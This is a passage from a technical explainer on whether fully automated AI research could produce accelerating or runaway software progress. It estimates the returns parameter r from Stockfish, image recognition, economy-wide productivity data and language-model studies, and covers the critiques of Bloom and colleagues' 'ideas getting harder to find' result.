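Counting a chip's output per day instead of per hour multiplies A by 24. This change of scale alters θ and c but not r or the threshold, which change only if the exponent does.

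An analyst who changes the measure but keeps a threshold of 1 can make a large error. In the example with r = 1.25, λ = 1 and a 12-month first doubling of A, let B = A². B first doubles in 6.2 months, and its measured r is 2.5, against a threshold of 2. Using r = 2.5 in the doubling-time formula with a threshold of 1 would give 18 months until B becomes infinite, when the correct figure is 93.

The best records of AI software progress concern training efficiency, the amount of computing needed to train a model to a given standard. The feedback, however, depends on runtime efficiency, the amount of computing needed to run a trained model. Davidson and Houlden relate the two with results from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper on how to divide training compute between model size and data. If researchers make a model Z times smaller without loss of performance, it takes Z times less computing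 to run. Each piece of training data also takes Z times less computing to process, and the smaller model needs Z times fewer pieces, so training takes Z² times less computing. Training efficiency therefore grows as the square of runtime efficiency.

Other improvements reduce the compute needed to train and run a model by similar amounts, so the exponent could lie anywhere between 1 and 2. But developers can also use better training efficiency to train a more capable model instead of one that needs less compute. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the gain in capability from doubling training efficiency is worth about two doublings in the number of AI researchers. Experiments with small AI models suggest about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5.

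They begin with Epoch's estimate for image recognition, an r of about 1.4 measured in training efficiency. The threshold for that figure depends on how training efficiency translates into AI research labour:

| How a doubling of training efficiency affects AI labour | Threshold for the measured r | Measured r divided by threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Half a doubling (smaller models that cost less to run) | 2 | 0.7 |
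| One doubling (training and running costs fall equally) | 1 | 1.4 |
| Two doublings (the gain also buys a more capable model) | 0.5 | 2.8 |

The same historical data imply a slowdown in the first row and a strong acceleration in the last. The last row involves the most guesswork because it requires estimating how many additional AI researchers would match a given gain in intelligence.

Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own estimates. Some of its data on reinforcement learning, where AI systems learn by trial and error, measure how much practice a system needs to learn a task. Needing half as much practice doesn't mean the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so an r above 1 on that measure doesn't directly apply to the feedback loop.

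Tadepalli notes that the level of technology in these models "has no natural units". He therefore gives AI research labour its own exponent and divides the growth of runtime efficiency directly by the growth of research input. The resulting ratio already includes m, so its threshold is always 1. An analyst who has only training data should instead state the assumed value of m and compare r with 1/m.

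### If people still do some of the research

Suppose a fixed human staff works alongside AI systems and either can replace the other. Research input is then the human contribution plus cA. Let s be the share of research input that comes from AI. A 1 percent rise in A raises total research input by s percent, so the growth rate of A rises with A only when λs > β, or:

s > 1/r

With r = 1.25, AI systems must supply more than 80 percent of effective research before progress accelerates, and with r = 2 they must supply more than half. The AI share rises as software improves, so progress can slow down at first and accelerate later even if r stays constant.

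Tadepalli models research as a set of tasks that can only partly substitute for one another. In this model, if AI systems can't do some of the tasks, a company has to wait for its human researchers to finish them, however efficient its AI systems are.

The formula limits total research when the ease of replacing one task with another is set to 0.61, the value Tadepalli chooses. If AI systems can do half of the tasks, research cannot exceed about six times what the human staff could do alone. If they can do 90 percent, the limit is about 370 times. Research input stops growing as it nears the limit, and the growth rate of A then falls as ideas get harder to find. Acceleration can continue without complete automation if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough as software improves.

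### If the stock of chips grows

When the number of chips rises at a constant rate, AI research input grows at the growth rate of A plus the growth rate of chips. If r is above 1, this makes the acceleration faster. If r is below 1, the growth rate of A no longer fades to zero. Jones's law makes it settle at:

growth of A = [r / (1 − r)] × (growth of chips)

With r = 0.5, software grows as fast as the stock of chips. With r = 0.8, it grows four times as fast. A field slightly below the threshold could therefore progress very rapidly at a steady rate. Epoch AI calls the assumption of fixed chips conservative because research input could grow faster if companies kept adding chips.

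If a company doubles the number of chips running AI researchers by taking chips away from serving customers, c doubles and the growth rate of A immediately rises by a factor of 2^λ. But the transfer doesn't change r, so it can't turn a slowdown into an acceleration.

These results concern the chips that run AI researchers. Research also needs chips for experiments, and a shortage of them could weaken or remove the feedback from additional AI researchers. Epoch AI warns that its model overstates the case for runaway progress if software gains don't greatly reduce the compute those experiments need. Data could be another missing input. Chan and colleagues note that after 2028 internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress, although AI systems can produce their own training data in areas such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers quickly.

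### If AI labour lags behind A

Under the equation I = cA, each software gain reaches researchers instantly. In practice, some gains reach the AI workforce only after a company trains a new model, and Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. If software's doubling time fell to a few weeks, training would take up most of each cycle.

Davidson and Houlden examine this with a variant of their model. Whenever the pace of software progress doubles, developers must also halve the length of training, which uses up one doubling of software efficiency. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after N doublings of software efficiency, it now doubles after N + 1. In the example with r = 1.25 and λ = 1, N goes from 5 to 6. Each doubling time is then 0.891 times the last instead of 0.871, and the total time for all doublings rises from 93 to 110 months. Progress still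 accelerates, but more slowly. Davidson and Houlden find that this makes little difference to their overall results.

The equation also treats quantity and quality of researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that, if so, enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If some discoveries need a very able researcher, doubling the number of copies of the same AI system less than doubles I. The effective m is then below 1, and the threshold for r is higher.

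### If λ and β change

Existing estimates of λ and β come from human research, and automation could push software far outside the range they cover. Researchers can make some gains only once. Tadepalli's examples include removing duplicate text from training data and balancing model size against the amount of data. As these gains run out, β may rise and r may fall. Davidson and Houlden point out that AI systems that automate only part of the research may also use up many of the easiest gains before full automation begins.

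The value of λ may change as the research workforce grows. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, the chips available to one leading developer today could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. A λ that fits a staff of thousands might be too high for a workforce a thousand times larger, because the extra researchers may repeat one another's work or have to wait for long experiments that must be run in sequence. If λ fell below β at that scale, progress would begin to slow even though r was above 1 when people did the research.

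## Reading r from falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find. It compares the pace of progress in several industries with the amount of research behind it. It finds that research effort has risen substantially while research productivity, the growth rate of A divided by research input I, has fallen sharply.

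To find r, an analyst has to compare the fall in research productivity with the growth of A. The fall alone doesn't show that r is below 1, because research productivity falls in every field where research input grows and the pace of progress stays constant, and some of those fields have an r well above 1.

### Counting effective researchers

Few industries publish a count of their researchers, so Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker. The result is the number of such workers the budget could hire, which they call the effective number of researchers. A field that spends $100 million when the wage is $100,000 has 1,000 effective researchers. If it later spends $300 million when the wage is $150,000, it has 2,000.

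In *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) measure research spending for the whole American economy as investment in intellectual property products, a national accounts category that includes research and development. They measure progress as the growth of total factor productivity (TFP). The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes this series after subtracting the contribution of research spending, so the economists add that contribution back.

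Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35 percent a year. To measure the research behind it, Bloom and colleagues collect the research budgets of more than 35 companies. In their broad measure, they count all research spending by specialised firms such as Intel, but count spending by conglomerates such as IBM only in proportion to the share of each company's patents that concern semiconductors. In their narrow measure, they apply the patent share to every company.

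On the broad measure, doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An 18-fold rise between 1971 and 2014 works out to 6.7 percent a year. Since transistor counts kept growing at a roughly constant rate, research productivity fell by about 6.7 percent a year.

The choice of wage affects these figures. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented, so the average graduate wage would rise more slowly than the wage of a worker of constant ability. Dividing research spending by the average graduate wage would then overstate the growth of research input. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeat the calculations with a wage that grows one percentage point a year faster, and again with GDP per person instead of the wage. They judge the results broadly similar because the falls in productivity are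 so large.

### From falling productivity to β and r

Dividing Jones's law by research input gives research productivity:

research productivity = θ A^(−β) I^(λ−1)

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time turns this into growth rates. If p is the rate at which research productivity falls, then:

p = β × (growth of A) + (1 − λ) × (growth of I)

The first term is the effect of ideas getting harder to find. The second is the effect of duplicated work, which lowers output per researcher whenever the research workforce grows and λ is below 1. With λ = 1 the second term vanishes, so β is p divided by the growth of A. Since r is then 1/β:

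r = (growth of A) / p

On a balanced growth path, the same formula holds for any λ. The growth rate of A is constant there, so research productivity falls as fast as research input rises, and p equals the growth rate of I. Dividing the growth rate of A by p therefore gives λ/β.

With λ = 1 or balanced growth, r therefore exceeds 1 when A grows faster than research productivity falls. Suppose two fields make steady progress while research input grows 20 percent a year in each, so research productivity falls 20 percent a year in both. If A grows 30 percent a year in the first field, its r is 1.5, and if A grows 10 percent a year in the second, its r is 0.5.

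Fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips therefore speeds up if each gain in A raises research input by a larger percentage than it lowers research productivity, no matter how long productivity has been falling.

### Moore's law and the whole economy

For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at about 3.1, assuming λ = 1, so r is about 0.32. They calculate that the economy must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate, which means research productivity falls about 5 percent a year. TFP grew about 1.7 percent a year, roughly a third as fast as research productivity fell.

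For Moore's law, research productivity fell faster, at 6.7 percent a year, but transistor counts grew 35 percent a year. That gives a β of about 0.19 and an r of about 5.2, roughly 16 times its value for the whole economy.

Doubling A lowers research productivity by 12 percent with the β for Moore's law and by 88 percent with the β for the whole economy. If research input doubled along with A, as it would with full automation and fixed chips, the growth rate of A would rise by 75 percent with the Moore's law β and fall by 77 percent with the economy-wide β.

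The appendix also covers other fields. The figures below use GDP per person in place of the wage. The last column gives r, which is 1/β except for Moore's law, where the published β is too heavily rounded and r comes from the two growth rates instead.

| Field | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn yields, first measure of research | 1969–2009 | 8.7% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
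| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 4.4% | 2.6 | 0.38 |
| US agriculture, US research | 1970–2007 | 2.4% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Listed companies, by sales | three decades | 10.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Semiconductor industry, by TFP | 1975–2011 | 4.4% | 0.3 | about 3 |
| Moore's law | 1971–2014 | 5.6% | 0.2 | about 6 |

The fall in research productivity is a poor guide to r in this table. It was 4.4 percent a year in both the whole economy and the semiconductor industry, but r is about eight times larger for semiconductors. Research productivity fell fastest among listed companies, whose r is at the threshold.

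The two semiconductor rows cover much the same research but give different values of r, because transistor counts grew faster than the industry's measured productivity. Each measure would need its own threshold if it fed back into research, just as training efficiency and runtime efficiency each need their own for AI software.

Estimates of β also vary with the measure of research input. Bloom and colleagues estimate β twice for each crop, using different definitions of the relevant research. For corn, β is 6.3 on one definition and 3.7 on the other. For cotton, β is 1.6 on one definition and −1.8 on the other, under which research productivity rose by 2.4 percent a year. A negative β means that ideas became easier to find, and λ/β then no longer measures returns. The negative cotton estimate is an exception to the claim in their abstract that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere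 we look".

The choice of wage matters most where progress is slow. Letting the wage grow one percentage point faster lowers β for the whole economy from 3.1 to 2.5 and raises r from 0.32 to 0.40. For Moore's law, the same change raises r from 5.2 to about 6. Neither change brings r near 1.

### When growth is speeding up or slowing down

Progress in a young field may not be steady. Let h be the proportional rate at which the growth rate of A is itself changing. If A grows 30 percent a year and h is 3 percent, A will be growing 30.9 percent a year one year later. As in the balanced-growth derivation, h is the push from rising research input minus the drag from harder ideas:

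h = λ × (growth of I) − β × (growth of A)

Solving for β and dividing λ by the result gives the corrected formula for r:

r = λ × (growth of A) / [λ × (growth of I) − h]

Suppose A grows 30 percent a year and research input 20 percent. The simple ratio of growth rates is 1.5. The corrected values are:

| h | Yearly fall in research productivity | r if λ = 1 | r if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3% | 23% | 1.30 | 1.15 |
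| 0 | 20% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3% | 17% | 1.76 | 2.14 |

The simple ratio is too low when growth is speeding up. With λ = 1 and h = 3 percent, rising research input alone would raise the growth rate of A by 20 percent a year. The growth rate actually rises by 3 percent a year, so the growing difficulty of finding ideas must lower it by 17 percent a year. With λ = 0.5, rising research input alone would raise the growth rate by only 10 percent a year, so the drag is 7 percent and the implied β is much smaller.

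If λ = 1, dividing the growth rate of A by p gives the correct r even when growth isn't steady. Research productivity falls at rate p, which equals the growth rate of I minus h. In the last row p is 17 percent, so r is 30/17, or 1.76. If λ is below 1, part of the fall comes from duplicated work, so the analyst has to subtract (1 − λ) times the growth rate of I from p before calculating β.

This correction can move an estimate across the threshold. If A grows 18 percent a year and research input grows 20 percent, the simple ratio is 0.9. With h = 3 percent, the corrected r is 1.06 for λ = 1 and 1.29 for λ = 0.5.

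Measuring h is difficult, however. If h is 3 percent a year, growth of 30 percent a year rises to about 35 percent after five years. An analyst whose estimates of yearly growth might be off by five points could not tell that acceleration from none.

### Disputes over the research input

In a long critique from outside academic economics, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) argue that small changes in what counts as research could overturn the result for Moore's law. They reduce the 18-fold rise in four steps.

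Counting only semiconductor research at every company cuts the rise to eightfold, a figure that Bloom and colleagues also report. The other steps are assumptions by Guzey and colleagues. They suppose that half of today's semiconductor research serves other products, such as solar cells and sensors. They also suppose that the most talented engineers moved into software, so the average semiconductor researcher produces a quarter as many ideas, and that the companies have become older and more bureaucratic, which further halves output per researcher.

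Each step changes the growth of research input, so each implies a different r when transistor counts grow 35 percent a year:

| Research input counted | Rise, 1971–2014 | Yearly growth | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad measure | 18-fold | 6.7% | 5 |
| Only semiconductor research | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7 |
| Half of it relevant to chip density | 4-fold | 3.2% | 11 |
| Average researcher a quarter as productive | none | 0% | no finite value (β = 0) |
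| Ageing companies | halved | −1.6% | not defined (β below 0) |

Guzey and colleagues present this as a hypothetical exercise, and they think it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. But if they are right about the direction of the error, r for Moore's law is higher than the published figures imply. For r to be as low as 1, research input would have had to grow 35 percent a year, a rise of more than three millionfold. A plausible error in the research input could therefore change the exact value of r for transistor counts, but it would not bring r down to 1.

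Mismeasured research input is a less plausible explanation for a low r in the whole economy. Erdil and colleagues calculate that between 1948 and 2014 research input grew 5.15 percent a year and TFP 1.41 percent, a simple ratio of 0.27. Over the whole period, research input rose nearly thirtyfold and TFP about 2.5-fold. For r to be 1, research input would also have to have risen only 2.5-fold, so the measured rise would be more than ten times too large. If the average researcher had become only a quarter as productive, as in the semiconductor exercise, r would still be a little under 0.5.

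Dividing research spending by a wage is meant to adjust for differences in talent. Bloom and colleagues reason that less able researchers earn less, so hiring them adds less to spending. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay varies far less than ability. They give the example of Steve Wozniak, the engineer and Apple co-founder, whom Hewlett-Packard paid $25,000 a year in 1976, only 1.22 times the average for men with a four-year degree. Erdil and colleagues point to a related argument by the economists Ekerdt and Wu that dividing by average wages may not account for newly hired researchers being less productive than the average one.

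Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb replied to the critique in September 2021, and Guzey and colleagues print the reply. The four economists argue that their finding would be wrong only if the number of researchers of constant quality working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005, and they ask whether anyone really believes that. This is a good defence of the claim that β is above 0, but it doesn't establish how large β is, which an analyst needs to know to calculate r.

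### Units of ideas and the measure of progress

Guzey and colleagues also object to how the four economists define an idea. Research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold if each idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, because the yearly increase in transistors per chip was more than a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971. Historical transistor counts fit both definitions.

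Measuring research productivity by fixed additions or by percentage gains gives the same r, because the first measure belongs to the φ version of Jones's law and the second to the β version. On Guzey and colleagues' numbers, transistor counts grew about 32.5 percent a year and additions per researcher grew about 25.7 percent. With λ = 1, additions per researcher grow at φ times the rate of transistor counts, so φ is 0.79 and β is 0.21. The 18-fold fall in percentage gains per researcher, at 6.7 percent a year, also gives a β of 0.21, so r is 4.8 either way.

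The choice of quantity for A does affect r. In their medical cases, Bloom and colleagues measure progress in years of life saved, because life expectancy tends to rise by steady amounts rather than steady percentages. Guzey and colleagues object that Bloom and colleagues define an idea to fit the past pace of progress, so that measured productivity depends only on the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues reply that ideas have no natural unit and that they are studying exponential growth. For AI software, the feedback loop determines the choice of A, because AI research labour has to be proportional to it.

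According to Guzey and colleagues, US TFP has grown by steady amounts since 1950, so its percentage growth has been falling. When A rises in a straight line, its growth rate falls at the same percentage rate as A rises, so h is minus the growth rate of A. With the average rates for 1948 to 2014, the formula for changing growth gives an r of 0.21 if λ = 1 and 0.18 if λ = 0.5, compared with 0.27 from the simple ratio. Bloom and colleagues make the same point in their reply, arguing that if even steady additions require exponentially growing research, exponential growth must be getting harder to achieve.

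The most damaging objection is that TFP is a poor measure of ideas. Guzey and colleagues note that American TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16 percent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. In Italy TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although real income per person had doubled. They also argue that TFP misses most of the value of free products such as Wikipedia, which replaced encyclopedias that people used to buy.

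If TFP undercounts new ideas, the true growth of A is higher than 1.41 percent a year and r is higher than 0.27. For r to reach 1 on a balanced path, A would have to grow 5.15 percent a year, more than three and a half times the measured rate. Guzey and colleagues believe that economists are massively undermeasuring innovation. Their argument weakens the estimate of r for the whole economy, but they offer no corrected growth rate from which to calculate a new one.

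The four economists accept that the individual cases could mislead, because research in any narrow field may run into diminishing returns while new fields keep opening, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. They rely on the economy-wide figures to address this problem, so the doubts about TFP matter more for their general conclusion than for Moore's law, where researchers can count transistors directly.

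### Refitting the American data

Erdil and colleagues tested whether data for the whole economy are informative enough to estimate r. They fitted a version of Jones's law with random shocks to Bloom and colleagues' yearly series for 1948 to 2014. The shocks are necessary because TFP fell in some years, which the exact law doesn't allow when research input is positive. They chose the values of λ and β that make the observed data most probable.

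The best fit has λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, which gives an r of 0.245. The standard errors are very large, about 0.8 for λ and 2.5 for β, because TFP and research input rose almost in step. Their correlation is 0.974, so a statistical fit can't separate their effects. Erdil and colleagues estimate that the 67 yearly observations contain only about as much information on the separate values of λ and β as three independent ones would.

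The ratio λ/β is easier to estimate, as it is for any field in steady growth. Erdil and colleagues checked this by refitting the model to 100 resampled versions of the data. In the 94 versions where λ came out positive, the median r was 0.251, with a standard error of 0.056. An r of 1 is about 13 standard errors above that median.

In the other six, λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. Erdil and colleagues dismiss these values as unrealistic but treat the result as a warning about the data. Six negative values in 100 imply a probability of about 0.06 of getting a positive λ by chance, and a separate test gives 0.13. Neither is below the usual 0.05 threshold for rejecting λ = 0, so the series give only weak evidence that measured research input affects TFP at all.

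They conclude that this strengthens Guzey and colleagues' criticism of the research input, since a well-chosen input should improve the fit. In their view, a reader who already believes that λ is well above 0 for this input can trust both the low r and the finding that ideas get harder to find, but one who doubts it has little reason to accept the precise figure of 0.32.

The standard error of 0.056 covers only random variation around Jones's law. It doesn't cover the possibility that spending divided by a wage is the wrong measure of research, or that TFP is the wrong measure of ideas. An r of 0.25 for the whole economy therefore depends on a prior belief that more researchers produce faster progress. The feedback loop depends on the same belief, because adding AI researchers would not speed up progress if λ were zero.

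## Estimating r for software from historical data

Estimating r for AI software requires historical data on software itself, because transistor counts and national productivity measure other things. An analyst chooses one series for software efficiency (A) and another for research input (I), then picks a method to estimate λ and β, or at least their ratio, from the two. Erdil and colleagues did this for a chess engine and four other kinds of software, and several later estimates for AI start from their results.

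These estimates are history. They describe years in which people did the research and had more computing power to work with each year.

### Choosing an efficiency series

Nobody can observe software efficiency directly, so analysts infer it from how much computing a task took at different dates. Machine learning has two main approaches. One is to fix a benchmark and a pass mark, then record how the computing needed to reach that mark falls over time. The other is to fit a statistical model that predicts performance from the resources used, then derive a single average efficiency figure from it. Erdil and colleagues find neither completely satisfactory but consider both better than no measure.

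For image recognition, two approaches to measuring training efficiency put r on opposite sides of 1. OpenAI found that efficiency doubled about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, while Epoch AI's researchers, using the other approach, found a doubling every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. By the count that Erdil and colleagues use, the number of researchers doubled about every 13 months. Dividing that doubling time by the doubling time of efficiency gives an r of about 0.8 with OpenAI's figure and 1.45 with Epoch AI's. The periods differ, so part of the gap may be a real change in the pace of progress.

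A single efficiency figure also leaves out variation across problem sizes and benchmarks. Some innovations save far more computing on large problems than on small ones, and the compute needed to pass a narrow benchmark can fall sharply while the compute needed to pass a broader one hardly changes.

### Choosing an input series

Analysts have measured research input by spending and by the number of researchers, patents, paper authors and experiments. Each measure can leave out something that matters. A count of programmers misses growth in computing power for experiments and ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields. A change in patent law can alter the number of patents without changing the amount of research.

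Analysts must also judge where to draw the boundary of the field. For computer chess, they could count only the people who work on the leading engines, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. Erdil and colleagues note that in a new field the narrow count can grow much faster than the broad one because it starts from a lower base.

They propose, as a minimum test, that the data should rule out λ = 0, where the chosen input has no effect on progress. In practice many input series fail this test, so analysts often have to choose between them based on their prior beliefs.

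### Four estimation methods

The methods differ mainly in how much data they need.

| Method | Least data needed | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing growth rates | Average growth of A and of I | r alone |
| Linear regression | Many short periods, with A rising in every one | λ and β |
| Maximum likelihood | Growth of A over at least four periods, and usually far more | λ and β |
| Bayesian updating | One growth figure, plus prior beliefs | A probability distribution for λ, β and r |

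Dividing growth rates is the quickest method, but it is reliable only near balanced growth. Bloom and colleagues used a variant that divides the fall in research productivity between an early and a late decade by the rise in A between them. Erdil and colleagues estimate that the resulting error in β is only a few percent for the whole US economy. They still advise against the variant because anyone with enough data to use it can use a better method.

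Linear regression can estimate λ and β by fitting the logarithm of Jones's law to growth measured over many short periods. The coefficients on log A and log I are −β and λ. The method fails if A stalls or falls in any period, because growth is then zero or negative and has no logarithm. Longer periods can average out the declines, but the formula assumes that research input hardly changes within a period.

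Regression also gives imprecise estimates of λ and β when A and I rise together, as they did in the US productivity data. Even if their logarithms have a correlation of only 0.9, 100 observations separate λ from β about as well as 19 observations of uncorrelated series would.

Erdil and colleagues added random shocks to Jones's law and refit it to the US productivity data by maximum likelihood. This method can allow for sudden breakthroughs and for years in which A falls, but the analyst has to choose how to model the shocks. Erdil and colleagues consider one version in which chance affects the productivity of each unit of research separately, and another in which it affects all research done at the same moment alike. They report that this choice substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r.

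Bayesian updating uses the same kind of model but starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing the data. The data shift and narrow the prior into a posterior distribution. Even one observation is enough to do this, but with so little data nobody can check whether the model fits, and the result can depend heavily on the prior.

### Stockfish, a chess engine with daily records

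Stockfish is one of the strongest chess programs, and its developers publish unusually good records. They test each proposed change on a shared platform called Fishtest, and Erdil and colleagues use the number of tests completed per day as research input. They calculate 255 data points for efficiency from the program's measured Elo gains, treating a gain of about 99 points as equivalent to doubling the computing time.

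Stockfish's progress includes a sudden jump in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues therefore fitted a version of Jones's law whose random shocks can include large upward jumps. They judged the uncertainty by refitting the model 100 times:

| Parameter | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| β | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| r = λ/β | 0.83 | 0.15 |

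The best estimate of r is below the threshold of 1, but only by a little more than one standard error, so the data don't rule out an r of 1. If AI research followed these values, with AI labour proportional to A, the growth rate would fall by only about 6 percent with each doubling of efficiency.

Dividing the growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency (55 percent a year) by that of the number of tests (23 percent) gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value of 0.83. This method is accurate only if efficiency can keep growing at the same rate. With an r of 0.83, input growth of 23 percent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent. At Stockfish's average rates, the fitted law implies that the efficiency growth rate was shrinking by about 17 percent a year.

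Erdil and colleagues' Stockfish fit gives some evidence that the chosen input matters, unlike their refit of the US productivity data. If λ were zero, a result this strong would occur only about 0.4 percent of the time. They also fitted the model to the first 80 percent of the data, a cut-off they chose to include the 2020 jump, and used it to predict the rest. The remaining data were about 16 times as probable with a free λ as with λ = 0, which they call a slight advantage.

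Epoch AI gives its Stockfish estimate more weight than its estimates for other software because the Stockfish data are the best available. It describes the result as weak evidence against runaway progress if AI research resembles chess programming, though that resemblance is uncertain. Each Stockfish test requires a programmer's idea and the computing time to try it, so the input series reflects computing time as well as research labour.

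### Four fields with one growth figure each

For most software, the published efficiency data consist of an average rate of improvement over several years. Erdil and colleagues found such averages for image recognition, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming. SAT solvers determine whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under a set of numerical limits.

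They had no staff or budget records for these fields, so they used OpenAlex, an open database of research papers, to count how many different people had published on each subject. For image recognition, they counted people with a paper that OpenAlex labels as both computer vision and deep learning. For the other three fields, they used a single label. This count gives someone with one minor paper the same weight as a full-time specialist, and it misses company researchers who don't publish. Many of the people counted may have been applying the software instead of making it more efficient.

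The table shows the data and the results. The doubling times for authors are worked back from the published ratios of growth rates.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubles every | Authors double every | r from dividing growth rates | r from Bayesian updating: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
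| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8.3 years | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

Jones's law has three unknown constants even without random shocks, so one growth figure cannot determine them. Erdil and colleagues therefore start from deliberately vague priors, under which r has a median of 1 and a 90 percent interval from about 0.03 to 37.5. Updating on the growth figure narrows this interval so much that, for image recognition, the ratio of its upper bound to its lower bound falls from more than 1,000 to three.

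The interval for r narrows partly because of the prior. Erdil and colleagues chose the prior so that steady exponential growth in both series is the typical outcome, which ties r to the ratio of growth rates. They acknowledge that this choice significantly affects the results. The data constrain λ and β individually much less than they constrain r. For image recognition, the intervals are 0.29 to 6.02 for λ and 0.22 to 4.05 for β.

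All four median estimates of r are above 1. For linear programming, r is only slightly more likely than not to exceed 1, while for image recognition and reinforcement learning the probability is more than 75 percent. Only the SAT interval lies entirely above 1, but the SAT efficiency figure is the least direct of the four. Erdil and colleagues derive it by combining the two-year doubling time of Moore's law with a statement in a paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as hardware.

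The vision and reinforcement learning figures also measure training compute and the amount of practice needed, so a threshold of 1 doesn't apply to them directly.

### Adjusting the figures for language models

In the Forethought report, Eth and Davidson estimate r for the AI systems most likely to automate research, which they expect to develop from large language models. They start with the image-recognition estimate of 1.4 and treat the other four kinds of software as less relevant. They also mention a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch AI, which suggested that r for language models is at least as high.

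As an outside check, Eth and Davidson look at algorithms in general. The median class of algorithms improved 28 percent a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew about 7 percent a year, which gives an r of around 4. They advise treating this estimate with a lot of caution. Close to half of the classes hardly improved, so a slightly different sample could have put the median, and therefore r, near zero.

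They then adjust r for features of language models that the historical figures leave out:

| Adjustment | Direction | Size | Range for r afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains that multiply with better training algorithms | Up | Up to 2 times | Not given separately |
| New capabilities that efficiency figures miss | Up | Plausibly 2 times | About 1 to 4 |
| Fixed computing hardware | Down | About half | About 0.5 to 2 |

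The first adjustment covers improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, better prompts, software that lets a model use tools, and faster text generation. These gains multiply with those from better training algorithms, so their doublings add up. If one year's research doubles training efficiency and better prompting and tools provide another doubling, software has doubled twice. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single improvements of this kind often raised performance on particular tasks by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would.

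This adjustment is sound only if the research input already includes the people who produced the extra gains. If other researchers did the work, the analyst has to add them to the input, and r rises by less.

The second adjustment accounts for the value of new abilities. Efficiency figures measure how much compute software needs for an existing task, so they miss part of the gain when a model can do something new. Eth and Davidson argue that new capabilities account for most of the recent growth in AI's usefulness, noting that developers were much more excited by the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 than by a cheaper version of GPT-3.5. This supports raising r but doesn't show by how much, so the factor of 2 is a guess.

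Applying both adjustments in full to 1.4 would give 5.6, which is outside Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4. That range is therefore an overall judgement, not the product of the separate steps, and they describe it as a best guess with high uncertainty. The final reduction, which allows for the extra computing power that past researchers had, lowers the range to 0.5 to 2, so it includes the threshold again.

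### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Davidson and Houlden later estimated r at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting for limits on computing power and for AI systems becoming smarter. In another 2025 study, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r separately for different areas of AI research. Their central estimates for three areas range from 1.2 to 1.9, and Chan and colleagues used that range to project a tenfold speed-up.

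Tadepalli made a new estimate of r in 2026 by dividing growth rates. His preferred measure of efficiency is the fall in the computing needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This measures runtime efficiency, which the feedback loop depends on. The figure comes from the prices of a few open models over a short period, so he pools it with three estimates of training efficiency. At the pooled rate, efficiency doubles about every 9 months.

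He measures research input by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has doubled about every 9.7 months since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The resulting r is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The runtime measure alone would give about 1.36.

With the same staff figures, r varies widely depending on the efficiency estimate used. Forethought estimates that language models double in efficiency every 6 months, which would give an r of 1.6. This is a midpoint between a training estimate of 8 months and a running-cost estimate of nearly 4 months, and the running-cost estimate also includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. The 8-month figure gives an r of 1.2, and the slow end of its uncertainty range, 14 months, gives 0.7.

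Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of his inputs to test which one matters most. In 56 percent of the draws, r exceeded 1. He warns against treating such shares as probabilities, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an intelligence explosion, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

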